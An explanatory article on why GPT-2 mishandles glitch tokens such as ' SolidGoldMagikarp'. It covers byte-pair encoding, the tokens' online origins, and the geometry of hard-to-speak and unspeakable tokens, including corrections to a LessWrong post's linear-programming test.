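# Why GPT-2 cannot say some of its own tokens: the mechanistic explanation of SolidGoldMagikarp-like glitch tokens

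## What glitch tokens are and how they were found

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that reliably causes erratic behaviour. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, which was originally a Reddit username. In early 2023, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat that string got back the word "distribute". GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has the same string in its vocabulary. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so anyone can inspect the numbers that represent the string in the model. That made GPT-2 the natural place to look for an explanation, although the strangest behaviour came from its successors.

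A token is a piece of text, from one byte to a long string, that a model reads or writes as a single unit. Definitions of a glitch token differ slightly. *Glitch Tokens*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where most of the early work appeared, defines one as a token that causes anomalous output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) applies the name to tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. The two groups overlap heavily but are not identical. It is clearer to use "glitch token" for a token that causes anomalous output and "under-trained token" for one that the model seldom or never saw in training.

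### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to split words. The procedure starts with a body of text in which every character is a separate symbol. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, replaces each occurrence of the most frequent pair with one new symbol, and repeats. If "t" followed by "h" is the most common pair, "th" becomes a symbol, and some rounds later "th" followed by "e" may become "the". Each of these merges adds one symbol to the vocabulary. GPT-2 starts with the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, makes 50,000 merges and adds one marker for the end of a text, which gives 50,257 tokens.

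The procedure does not check whether a string is a word, so a username that recurs thousands of times on one website can become a token just as an ordinary noun can. Intermediate strings also keep their own entries. The procedure built "GoldMagikarp" on the way to " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the shorter string remains in the vocabulary whether or not it ever occurs outside the longer name. Tokens are numbered in the order they were added. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453, so the full name entered at roughly the 43,200th merge.

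A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can be built from different text than the model is trained on, and Land and Bartolo trace glitch tokens to this disconnect. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. If a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the training text, it can have a place in the vocabulary even though the model gets almost no practice reading or predicting it.

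### One token's path through GPT-2

When a prompt contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer replaces the string with the number 43453. GPT-2 uses this number to look up one row in a matrix of 50,257 rows. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest version of the model. GPT-2 doesn't receive the spelling, so if it has learned nothing useful about row 43453, it cannot use the letters instead. It adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and passes the sum through a series of layers, which mix in information from the earlier tokens. The last layer produces a vector of the same length, the final activation *h*, which the output step takes as input.

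There the model compares *h* with one output vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token *i*, its logit, is the dot product

*zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h*,

which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. A token scores high when its output vector is long and points in much the same direction as *h*. A further formula, *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*), converts the logits into probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. At temperature 0 the program simply picks the token with the highest logit, every time.

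GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens ("tied weights"), so a token's embedding is also its output vector. To repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token at temperature 0, the layers must produce an *h* whose dot product with row 43453 exceeds its dot product with each of the other 50,256 rows. Whether such an *h* exists depends only on where the rows lie, so an oddly placed embedding can affect whether GPT-2 can write the token. Even if such an *h* exists, the layers may never produce it.

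### The discovery

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while working on a method for generating prompts at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The method fixes a target completion, then adjusts the input by gradient descent until the model gives that completion a high probability. Because the method moves through the space of embeddings, they wanted to know how that space is laid out. As Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) recount in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they ran k-means clustering, which groups vectors around central points called centroids. Many of the clusters contained related words. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centroid, they kept getting the same handful of strings, among them " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", along with control characters. These strings usually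 did not belong to the cluster whose centroid they were nearest to.

A web search turned up little about the strings, so the two asked ChatGPT about them and got "distribute". ChatGPT also replaced other tokens, consistently repeating " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". It answered "Followers" for " Smartstocks" at first and "406" a couple of weeks later. After that, it stalled at the opening quotation mark, as it did with most of the strange tokens.

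ChatGPT gave Rumbelow and Watkins no control over temperature and changed from day to day, so they moved their systematic work to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0 and put each token into twelve rewordings of a request to repeat a string. Some answers were evasions, such as "I can't hear you." Others replaced the token with an unrelated word or spelled out a word that wasn't in the prompt. A request to repeat "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk." Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that is a fragment of "newcomer". Some prompts also gave different answers on different runs, even though temperature 0 should prevent this. They guessed that several logits were nearly equal and that small rounding errors determined which token was chosen, but they did not test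 this.

They then tested all 50,257 tokens with the same kind of request. Pattern matching on the answers ruled out all but a few thousand. They gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, which narrowed the set to 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". Most of the confused ones are word endings that ChatGPT completed, returning "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". They separated the two groups by judgement, and reported that strangeness varied by degree, with no sharp boundary. Their published list of weird tokens later grew to 141.

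OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after the post, but glitch tokens persisted. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, recorded that GPT-4 treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Models from other companies also have glitch tokens. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described an exploration of two Chinese models in which simply asking for " Nameeee" to be repeated produced emoji or a mathematical expression.

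### Distance from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins at first wrongly supposed that the same strings turned up next to so many cluster centres because they had the shortest embeddings and so lay nearest to the origin of the space. They then hypothesised that the strings lay nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), published a day after the first post, they checked this in two sizes of GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. They also tested how well each model could repeat 85 of the anomalous strings, using 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings for comparison. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt showed three strings, each followed by its copy, and then the string to copy.

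| Model | Mean distance of all tokens from the centroid | Where most anomalous tokens lie | Anomalous strings repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | Nearest, at about 1.5 | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | Farthest, at about 3.3 | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | Nearest, at about 0.06 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

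The hypothesis thus held in GPT2-small and GPT-J, but the opposite was true in GPT2-xl, where the tokens nearest to the centroid are everyday ones such as " It" and " That". Even GPT2-small had exceptions, since "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable" are among the twenty or so tokens farthest from its centroid.

GPT2-xl also did best at repeating the anomalous strings, and Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might inhibit repetition. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only three models, which also differ in size and training. Closeness cannot be the whole cause, because GPT2-xl failed on about half of the strings even though most of them were among the tokens farthest from its centroid. Tied weights do not explain the differences in failure rate either. A commenter on the post pointed out that GPT-J, unlike GPT-2, has separate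 matrices for reading and writing tokens, yet GPT-J and GPT2-small failed at almost the same rate. In GPT-J, a token's embedding does not determine its output vector, so the same distance from the centroid may have quite different effects than in GPT-2.

The way the tokens were found also explains part of the pattern. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others, an effect called hubness. Another commenter noted that such points should lie close to the overall centroid, so a search for the tokens nearest to cluster centres will favour them. But hubness does not explain why the same strings bunch at the far edge of GPT2-xl's embedding space. These tokens are unusual in all three models, and Rumbelow and Watkins raised the possibility that their embeddings had barely moved from their starting values in training.

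The repetition scores also don't show for certain whether a model can output a given token. A model can assemble a string from shorter tokens, so a correct copy of "EStreamFrame" does not prove that it chose the single token "EStreamFrame", and a failed copy does not prove that it could not have chosen it. Rumbelow and Watkins freely called these tokens "unspeakable", but at that stage the word described what the models did under a few prompts and did not mean that any output was impossible.

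### Where the strings came from

Their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced most of the strings to specific places online. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida and Smartstocks are all usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The forum keeps a chart of its most prolific members, the "Hall of Counters". The token " davidjl" is a truncated form of another name on that chart, davidjl123, a user who Willison says made 163,477 posts.

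Other strings were never meant for human readers. "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" and the tokens ending in "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" come from the code of an online shop's page for a dress. "ForgeModLoader" appears in logs of the game Minecraft, "PsyNetMessage" in logs of Rocket League, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* attributes ten tokens to the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. A cluster including " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three more tokens in this cluster are pieces of the Japanese for "thirty-one", apparently because an ice-cream chain once sponsored a dungeon in the game. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" are the handles of two Bitcoin developers. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-".

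Rumbelow and Watkins had already drawn a partial explanation from this mixture. They proposed that OpenAI built the vocabulary from broadly scraped web content, then trained its models on more carefully selected text, which may have left out shop back ends, game logs and many Reddit threads. They conceded that they had no good argument for why such tokens should gather near the centroid.

One string on their list, " practition", did not fit this account. It looks like an ordinary part of English, and the third post said it would probably remain a mystery forever. Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, explained it by counting tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token " practition" occurs in 13 of the collection's files, " practitioner" in 9,942 and " practitioners" in 14,646. Byte-pair encoding created the fragment as a step towards the full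 words, and once those had their own tokens, they replaced the fragment in nearly all the places it had occurred. The remaining occurrences were mostly misspellings, broken lines and rare forms such as "practitioning". The token "ortunately" is a similar leftover, with 14 files against 4,329 for "fortunately". Lao Mein found that it also behaved like a glitch token, but that " volunte", with 34 files, did not.

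In the same counts, " SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" appear in no files, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in one and " petertodd" in 29. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have consecutive index numbers, 42089 and 42090, which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever occurred without the longer one. Such a shorter token disappears from the tokenized text once the longer token exists.

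Lao Mein nevertheless doubted that exclusion from the training data explains most glitch tokens, and left the argument for a later post. The counts give this doubt some support. Leftovers such as " practition" can be explained without missing documents, because the tokenizer merges them into longer tokens, and the 29 files containing " petertodd" suggest that the string was rare rather than excluded. Rarity doesn't explain every case either, since Rumbelow and Watkins's list includes ".[", the full stop and bracket that precede footnote numbers on Wikipedia, which appears in almost every OpenWebText file. Exclusion still looks like a good explanation for " SolidGoldMagikarp". The string was frequent enough to get its own token but is absent from OpenWebText, so it probably came from text that GPT-2 never trained on. However, OpenWebText is only a reconstruction of WebText, so the string may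 still have appeared in the original.

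## Hard-to-speak tokens: the first part of the explanation

On 26 February 2023, three weeks after Rumbelow and Watkins's first post, a LessWrong user called MadHatter published *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens in GPT2*. The post came out of the same training programme and is listed in LessWrong's index *MATS Program*. MadHatter looked only at GPT-2's output vectors and worked out what the final activation *h* would have to be for a given token to get the highest score. The post doesn't examine how the earlier layers produce *h*.

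MadHatter called a token hard to speak if another token scores higher when *h* points in the direction of the first token's embedding. A hard-to-speak token may still score highest when *h* points in a different direction. MadHatter also argued that some tokens can't score highest for any *h*. That stronger claim needs a separate test based on linear programming, and it later had to be corrected.

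### How a token can lose along its own direction

If *h* equals token *i*'s output vector *wᵢ*, then token *i* scores *wᵢ* · *wᵢ*, the square of the vector's length. Token *i* is hard to speak if some other token *j* scores more for the same *h*:

*wⱼ* · *wᵢ* > *wᵢ* · *wᵢ*.

Making *h* longer doesn't help, since that multiplies every score by the same factor.

The inequality can hold only if *wⱼ* is longer than *wᵢ*. Its left side equals |*wⱼ*| |*wᵢ*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, and its right side is |*wᵢ*|². Dividing both by |*wᵢ*| leaves |*wⱼ*| cos θ > |*wᵢ*|, and a cosine is never more than 1. The wider the angle, the longer *wⱼ* has to be. At 60 degrees it must be more than twice as long as *wᵢ*, and at a right angle the inequality cannot hold, however long *wⱼ* is.

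Three tokens with two-number output vectors are enough to show the effect. Let A = (1, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (−1, 2).

| Final activation *h* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), A's own direction | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | −5 | A |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −4 | −3 | A |

Along A's direction, B scores 2 and A only 1, so A is hard to speak. At (1, −2), A scores highest because the second entry of *h* lowers the scores of both B and C. In the last row, A's score is negative but still the highest, and only the ranking matters. Solving the inequalities shows that A ranks first whenever the second entry of *h* is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. This region covers a quarter of all directions, but its nearest edge is 45 degrees from A's vector.

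MadHatter thought such tokens would be very hard to produce in practice, assuming that a model usually produces a token most effectively by pointing *h* roughly at it. To produce a hard-to-speak token, GPT-2 would have to learn to point *h* somewhere else. If the token never occurred in training, GPT-2 was never trained to do this.

The assumption depends on where the origin of the space lies. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it can change which tokens count as hard to speak. In the example, the average of the three vectors is (2/3, 1). Subtracting it turns A into (1/3, −1), and A now wins along its own direction, although the same activations select A as before. TransformerLens, the software library MadHatter used, subtracts this average by default. This makes the test more sensible, because when all tokens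 are equally likely, a token's probability rises fastest in the direction of its output vector minus the average. Losing along one direction is still only an indirect sign that a token is difficult to produce.

### Which tokens the test finds

MadHatter's program takes the dot product of every output vector with every other, about 2.5 billion products in all. For each token, it finds the output vector that has the largest dot product with that token's vector. If that output vector belongs to a different token, the program prints the pair.

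The vectors in this comparison are GPT-2's embeddings with each entry rescaled. GPT-2 applies the scale factors to the vector from the last layer just before scoring, and TransformerLens folds them into the output vectors. Neel Nanda, who wrote the library, pointed out the difference in a comment on the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins. The lengths before and after scaling are closely related for most tokens but very different for rare ones. Since a winner's vector has to be longer than that of the token it beats, the test has to use the rescaled vectors. The test leaves out a constant that GPT-2 in effect adds to each token's score, and this omission led to one of the post's later corrections.

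For GPT-2 small, the program printed 59 tokens, of which 45 stand for single bytes. By GPT-2's numbering, 32 of these are ASCII control characters, such as tab, carriage return and delete. Only the newline is missing. Another twelve are bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. Land and Bartolo used a different method and also found that every control character in GPT-2's vocabulary except the newline appears untrained. They suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that it does not clean users' prompts.

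The remaining 14 tokens are printable, and many are familiar from Rumbelow and Watkins's list:

- " externalTo" and " externalToEVA"
- "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "rawdownload"
- "quickShip", "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline"
- " TheNitrome"
- two pieces of Japanese text
- three long runs of the characters "ÃÂ"

The token " pione", which looks like a leftover of "pioneer", outscores 11 of the 14 tokens and 53 of the full 59. A shorter run of the same characters outscores the three runs of "ÃÂ". For one token to outscore so many others, their vectors must all be shorter than its own and point partly in the same direction.

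MadHatter also printed the list for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, which has 33 printable hard-to-speak tokens. "rawdownload" beats 29 of them. Of the 14 tokens from GPT-2 small, all except "rawdownload" reappear, and " pione" has moved to the losing side. Which string wins therefore seems to be an accident of the particular model, while the losers are much more stable. The longer list also includes word fragments such as " practition", "ortunately", " subur", " councill" and " antidepress", similar to those that Lao Mein later traced to byte-pair encoding.

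" SolidGoldMagikarp" is on neither list, so it gets the highest logit when *h* points along its output vector in GPT-2 small or GPT-2 XL. This agrees with GPT-2's behavior in Land and Bartolo's tests, which confirmed a suspected under-trained token if its probability stayed below 1% on repetitive prompts. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. By contrast, their examples for GPT-2 XL, "InstoreAndOnline", " RandomRedditor" and "embedreportprint", are all on MadHatter's list for that model. Land and Bartolo chose these examples by hand, so the match shows only that some hard-to-speak tokens are also difficult to elicit.

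The lists of hard-to-speak tokens look too short to be the main explanation for Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition scores. GPT-2 small failed to repeat 67 of their 85 anomalous strings, and its 14 printable hard-to-speak tokens could account for at most about a fifth of those failures. The stronger claim, that no *h* can select certain tokens, doesn't account for any more. If the constant is left out, any such token also loses to another token when *h* points along its own direction, so it must already be on the list. GPT-2 XL was also much better at repeating the strings than GPT-2 small, even though it has more than twice as many printable hard-to-speak tokens.

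### The " pione" prediction

The test first appeared in a LessWrong comment, whose author applied the same code to GPT-2 small. The commenter reasoned that any straightforward attempt to output a hard-to-speak token at temperature 0 would produce the winning token instead. The commenter thought something like this probably explained ChatGPT's "distribute", and predicted that the equivalent word for GPT-2 small would be "pioneer" or "pioneers".

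The author tested the prediction and called it half-right. GPT-2 small could not be made to produce the hard-to-speak tokens, but it did not produce " pione" in their place.

If *h* had pointed along the output vector of "quickShip", for example, " pione" would have had the highest dot product. But " pione" did not appear in the outputs, so the prompts evidently did not produce an *h* in that direction, unless the neglected constant changed the ranking.

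This also weakens the evidence from the half of the prediction that came true. If *h* is nowhere near the directions that give a token the highest logit, the model will fail to produce that token whether or not it is hard to speak. The failures are therefore consistent with MadHatter's explanation, but also with others. Testing whether the explanation accounts for them would require recording *h* while GPT-2 is prompted to repeat one of these tokens and checking its direction.

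### Misreading a token and being unable to output it

A model can fail to repeat a token for two reasons. The token's embedding may carry too little information for the layers to identify the token. Or the layers may identify the token correctly but produce an *h* that gives another token a higher score. MadHatter's post addresses only the second reason.

Asking a model to spell a token helps to distinguish a failure to read it from a failure to say it. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a LessWrong post about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked the models to repeat tokens and to spell them with hyphens between the letters. Spelling is generally harder, because the model must have learned which letters the token contains, while repetition only requires copying from the prompt. But spelling doesn't require the model to output the token itself, so a model that can spell a token correctly but can't repeat it has evidently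 read it properly.

The spelling errors that Rumbelow and Watkins collected from GPT-3 suggest trouble with reading. When they asked it to spell " RandomRedditorWithNo", one answer was "S-A-N-M-A-K-E-R-E". Difficulty outputting the username as a single token cannot explain why the letters are wrong. GPT-3 either misread the token or had never learned to spell it.

One place to look for reading failures in GPT-2 small is its copying mechanism. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. When token *x* comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed *x* the first time and raises that token's score. The usual test gives the model a random sequence twice, so that meaning and grammar don't help. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) ran this test on GPT-2 small with sequences of 100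 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and scored the heads by where they attended. About 141 of the 50,257 tokens are known glitch tokens, so only about a quarter of such sequences contain one. A model could therefore do well on average and still fail on every glitch token.

A student project on LessWrong tested the hypothesis that glitch tokens harm GPT-2 small's performance more in complex tasks than in simple ones. In the complex task, the model received one of twelve requests to repeat a string, followed by "The string you said is:". Over 1,000 trials, it gave the exact string 34% of the time for ordinary tokens and 16% for glitch tokens. The simple task used no instructions. The prompt repeated a random sequence of tokens several times, and the model had to repeat it once more. The reported accuracy was about 90% for both groups, which seemed to show that glitch tokens did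 not affect plain copying.

The project also looked at individual attention heads. In a sequence of ten tokens repeated six times, the model's prediction error fell steeply as soon as the first repetition began. In a sequence of twenty tokens repeated twice, head 5 in layer 5, a known induction head, at first attended to the opening token and then followed the earlier copy token by token. Head 2 in the same layer, shown for comparison, attended to tokens irrelevant to the task.

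However, the author later found that the code for the simple task had mistakenly used ordinary tokens instead of glitch tokens, so the two matching scores came from the same kind of token. A rerun removed the apparent difference between the tasks, and the author wrote that there was no longer any strong reason to believe the main claim. The correction gives no new percentages. The 34% and 16% come from the other task and may still be correct, but they cannot show whether GPT-2 failed to read the token or failed to output it, because an exact copy requires both. The attention patterns do not settle this either, because they come from the faulty experiment and may show only how the head treats ordinary tokens.

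There is more direct evidence for " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself. A commenter on the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins wrote a version of their prompt-generation method that could change only a fixed share of the tokens in a paragraph. With 10% of the tokens changed, it fairly reliably got GPT-2 to output " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a probability above 99%, by inserting the token into the paragraph wherever possible. When the commenter penalised repetition, the method never succeeded in about an hour of trials. So GPT-2 can detect this token in a prompt and output it, at least when the prompt contains many copies.

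## Unspeakable tokens: the stronger claim and its corrections

MadHatter's stronger claim was that some tokens are unspeakable, meaning that no final activation *h* gives them the highest logit. At temperature 0, GPT-2 would never output these tokens, whatever the prompt. Researchers call such tokens "unargmaxable". The claim is about geometry, so one can prove or refute it from the output vectors.

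### Why a surrounded token cannot win

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In a plane, a rubber band stretched around the points traces its edge. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose that token *i*'s output vector lies inside the hull of the other output vectors. Then

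*wᵢ* = Σⱼ *aⱼwⱼ*,

where *j* runs over the other tokens and the *aⱼ* are the weights. Taking the dot product of both sides with *h* gives

*zᵢ* = Σⱼ *aⱼzⱼ*.

Without a bias, token *i*'s logit is therefore a weighted average of the other logits for every *h*. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high. If *wᵢ* lies strictly inside the hull, token *i* can tie for first place only when *h* is zero.

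In the earlier example, the output vectors were A = (1, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (−1, 2). A is hard to speak, but it has the highest logit at activations such as (1, −2). Adding a fourth token, D = (0, −2), puts A inside the triangle formed by the other three, because A = (6B + C + 4D)/11.

| Final activation *h* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
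| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | B |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | −5 | 4 | D |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −4 | −3 | 4 | D |

In every row, A's score is 6/11 of B's plus 1/11 of C's plus 4/11 of D's. D now has the highest score at both activations where A used to have it.

Token A can still have a substantial probability. The most favourable *h* gives it about 29% and B 39%, so a program that samples from the probabilities could output A. But an unspeakable token's probability can never exceed one half, because another token always has at least as much. The commenter who got GPT-2 to give " SolidGoldMagikarp" a probability above 99% showed that it is not unspeakable in that model.

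The converse also holds. If *wᵢ* lies outside the hull of the others, some flat surface separates it from them, and an *h* perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards *wᵢ*, makes token *i* the winner. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, uses the distance from *wᵢ* to the hull, which equals the largest lead that token *i* can have over its closest rival when *h* has length 1. For A without D, the distance is about 1.26. A token very close to the hull can win only narrowly, and a token whose vector exactly matches another's can at best tie. Pappalardo also counts tied tokens as unspeakable, because a tie-breaking rule, not the model, decides between them.

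*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the hull result for language models. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) points out that Thomas Cover studied the underlying problem in 1967.

Demeter and colleagues also looked for surrounded words in small language models with 50-, 100- or 200-dimensional vectors. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximation, which found 68% of the surrounded words in a ten-dimensional test with almost no false alarms. In one type of model, it flagged 6,155 words at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. These counts are rough because the researchers tuned the method separately for each model so that it flagged at least 1,000 words. For each model, they also took the 500 flagged words that reached the highest probabilities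 anywhere in the training text. In the 50-dimensional model, the highest probability each of these words reached was 0.004% on average, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 unflagged words.

The decline from 50 to 200 dimensions makes sense, since extra dimensions give each vector more directions in which it could score highest. But having few dimensions does not force any token to be unspeakable; that depends on how training arranges the vectors. Even in two dimensions, any number of different vectors of equal length can each score highest when the hidden state points in their direction. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) likewise finds that a small dimension limits the probability distributions a model can produce, but not which token can be the most probable.

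### The linear-programming test

MadHatter's test treats the search for a winning *h* as a linear programme, a problem in which a solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For GPT-2 small, the unknowns are the 768 entries of *h*. Each rival token *j* contributes one inequality,

(*wⱼ* − *wᵢ*) · *h* ≤ −*m*,

which requires token *i* to beat token *j* by at least a small margin *m*. Every entry of *h* must lie between −1 and 1. Among the activations that satisfy all this, the solver picks the one that gives token *i* the highest logit. MadHatter then scored the whole vocabulary at that activation to see which token came first.

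A commenter asked whether a stronger optimiser might find an activation that this one had missed. That is not a serious worry if the linear programme is set up correctly, because, apart from rounding errors, the solver either finds a solution or proves that the inequalities contradict one another.

MadHatter applied the test to the printable hard-to-speak tokens and published three sets of results.

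| Version of the test | Model | Tokens tested | Reported as unspeakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bias | GPT-2 small | 14 | 11 |
| Without the bias | GPT-2 XL | 33 | 4 |
| With the bias | GPT-2 XL | 33 | 33 |

In GPT-2 small, only "embedreportprint" and two of the long runs of "ÃÂ" passed. The four that failed in the first test of GPT-2 XL were " pione", " unintention", "Orderable" and "Nitrome". From these results, MadHatter guessed that a model as large as GPT-3 would have many hard-to-speak tokens but few or no unspeakable ones.

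An addendum reversed the result for GPT-2 XL. MadHatter had forgotten the bias, and with it included, all 33 tokens seemed to be unspeakable. In a later notice at the top of the post, MadHatter credited a user called ckkissane with pointing out an important bug that changes the conclusions, and wrote that there were probably more hard-to-speak tokens and fewer truly unspeakable ones than the text suggested. The notice does not describe the bug. MadHatter promised to correct the figures, but the post still shows the old ones.

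The printed code has at least one clear fault. It includes an inequality for every token in the vocabulary, even the token under test. When *j* and *i* are the same token, the left side is zero for every *h*, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ −*m*, which is false for any positive margin *m*.

However, solvers accept very small violations, and the default solver in current versions of SciPy, the library MadHatter used, has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If the margin is larger than the tolerance, the programme has no solution for any token, including " the". If the margin is within the tolerance, an all-zero *h* satisfies every inequality, so the programme has a solution for every token. Whether a solution exists therefore doesn't depend on the token.

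MadHatter's description of " externalTo" fits this reading closely. There was no solution with a margin of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, but reducing it to 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ gave an activation at which the token " exting" scored very slightly higher than " externalTo". MadHatter attributed that solution to numerical error and concluded that " externalTo" was unspeakable.

If the tested token scores highest in the vocabulary at the returned activation, that still proves, barring rounding errors, that it can win. If another token scores highest, the result is inconclusive. The programme maximises the token's own logit rather than its lead, which can push *h* to the edge of the region where the token wins. The top logits there are so close that rounding can put the wrong token first. For A, B and C, with each entry of *h* limited to between −1 and 1, the solver would approach (1, −1), where A and B both score 1, even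 though A leads B by a full point at (0, −1).

The 11 failures in GPT-2 small therefore don't show that any token is unspeakable. The 29 successes in GPT-2 XL are better evidence, since they show that those tokens can have the highest logit when there is no bias. The extra inequality may or may not be the bug that ckkissane found.

### How a bias makes the size of the activation matter

GPT-2's bias comes from its final normalisation step. This step subtracts the mean of the activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by the scale factor that TransformerLens folds into the output vectors, and adds a learned shift, which amounts to a constant *bᵢ* for each token. The logit becomes

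*zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*,

where *h* now stands for the activation after normalisation but before the scale and shift.

With these constants, the ranking can depend on the length of *h* as well as its direction. Suppose A has a bias of −10 and the only other tokens, B and C, have none. When *h* is (1, −2), A scores −9, below B's 0. When *h* is (20, −40), which has the same direction, A scores 10 and B still scores 0. A token outside the hull can rank first despite any fixed bias if *h* is long enough.

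A bias can also help a surrounded token. If D is present and A has a bias of +1, A ranks first in a limited region around *h* = 0. Demeter and colleagues correctly argued that a bias changes the bound on a surrounded word's probability only by a constant factor, but that factor can be enough to put the word first. Grivas and colleagues therefore included the bias in their test and also limited the size of the activation.

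This casts doubt on MadHatter's correction. In the first test, 29 of the 33 tokens in GPT-2 XL scored highest at some *h* without the bias. Each would also score highest with the bias at a large enough multiple of that *h*. So these 29 can be unspeakable only if GPT-2 XL cannot produce an activation that long.

Normalisation gives an activation's entries a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This fixes the activation's length at the square root of the number of entries, which is about 28 in GPT-2 small and 40 in GPT-2 XL. The printed code instead keeps each entry between −1 and 1. If some entries of a normalised activation are smaller than 1 in size, others must be larger, so the code excludes every normalised activation except those made up entirely of 1s and −1s.

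MadHatter did not show the code for the version with the bias. If that version kept the same limits, it searched almost entirely among activations that were too short, which would exaggerate the effect of the bias. A better test would allow any *h* up to length 40. A token that could not win anywhere in that range would be unspeakable in GPT-2 XL. The problem would still be convex, so a solver could prove that no winning activation exists.

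### What an exact test finds in GPT-2

Grivas and colleagues had tested GPT-2 the year before MadHatter's post. Their exact method is also a linear programme, but it leaves out the tested token's own row and includes any bias. It searches for the largest ball that fits inside the region where the token has the highest logit, with each entry of the activation limited to between −100 and 100. It returns the ball's centre, which is well away from any tie, whereas MadHatter's programme can return a point exactly at a tie.

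This method was too slow to run on every token, so they began with a quicker search. It first sets *h* equal to the token's own output vector, much as in the hard-to-speak test. If another token wins, the search reflects *h* across the surface where the two tokens tie, then tries again, up to 2,500 times. For A, B and C, one reflection turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), where A wins. With D present, the search would never succeed, and the exact method would be needed to determine whether A can win.

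They tested seven language models, which were GPT-2 small and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. The quick search found a winning activation for every token in all seven, in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. So none of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens is strictly inside the hull, including the 11 that MadHatter reported as unspeakable. The scaling in TransformerLens doesn't change this, because stretching the axes moves the points and the hull together.

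A token could pass this test and still be unspeakable. The test allows any activation with entries between −100 and 100, but GPT-2's normalisation produces only some of these. If a token had the highest logit only at activations that GPT-2 cannot produce, the size limit and the bias would make it unspeakable, even though other vectors do not surround it.

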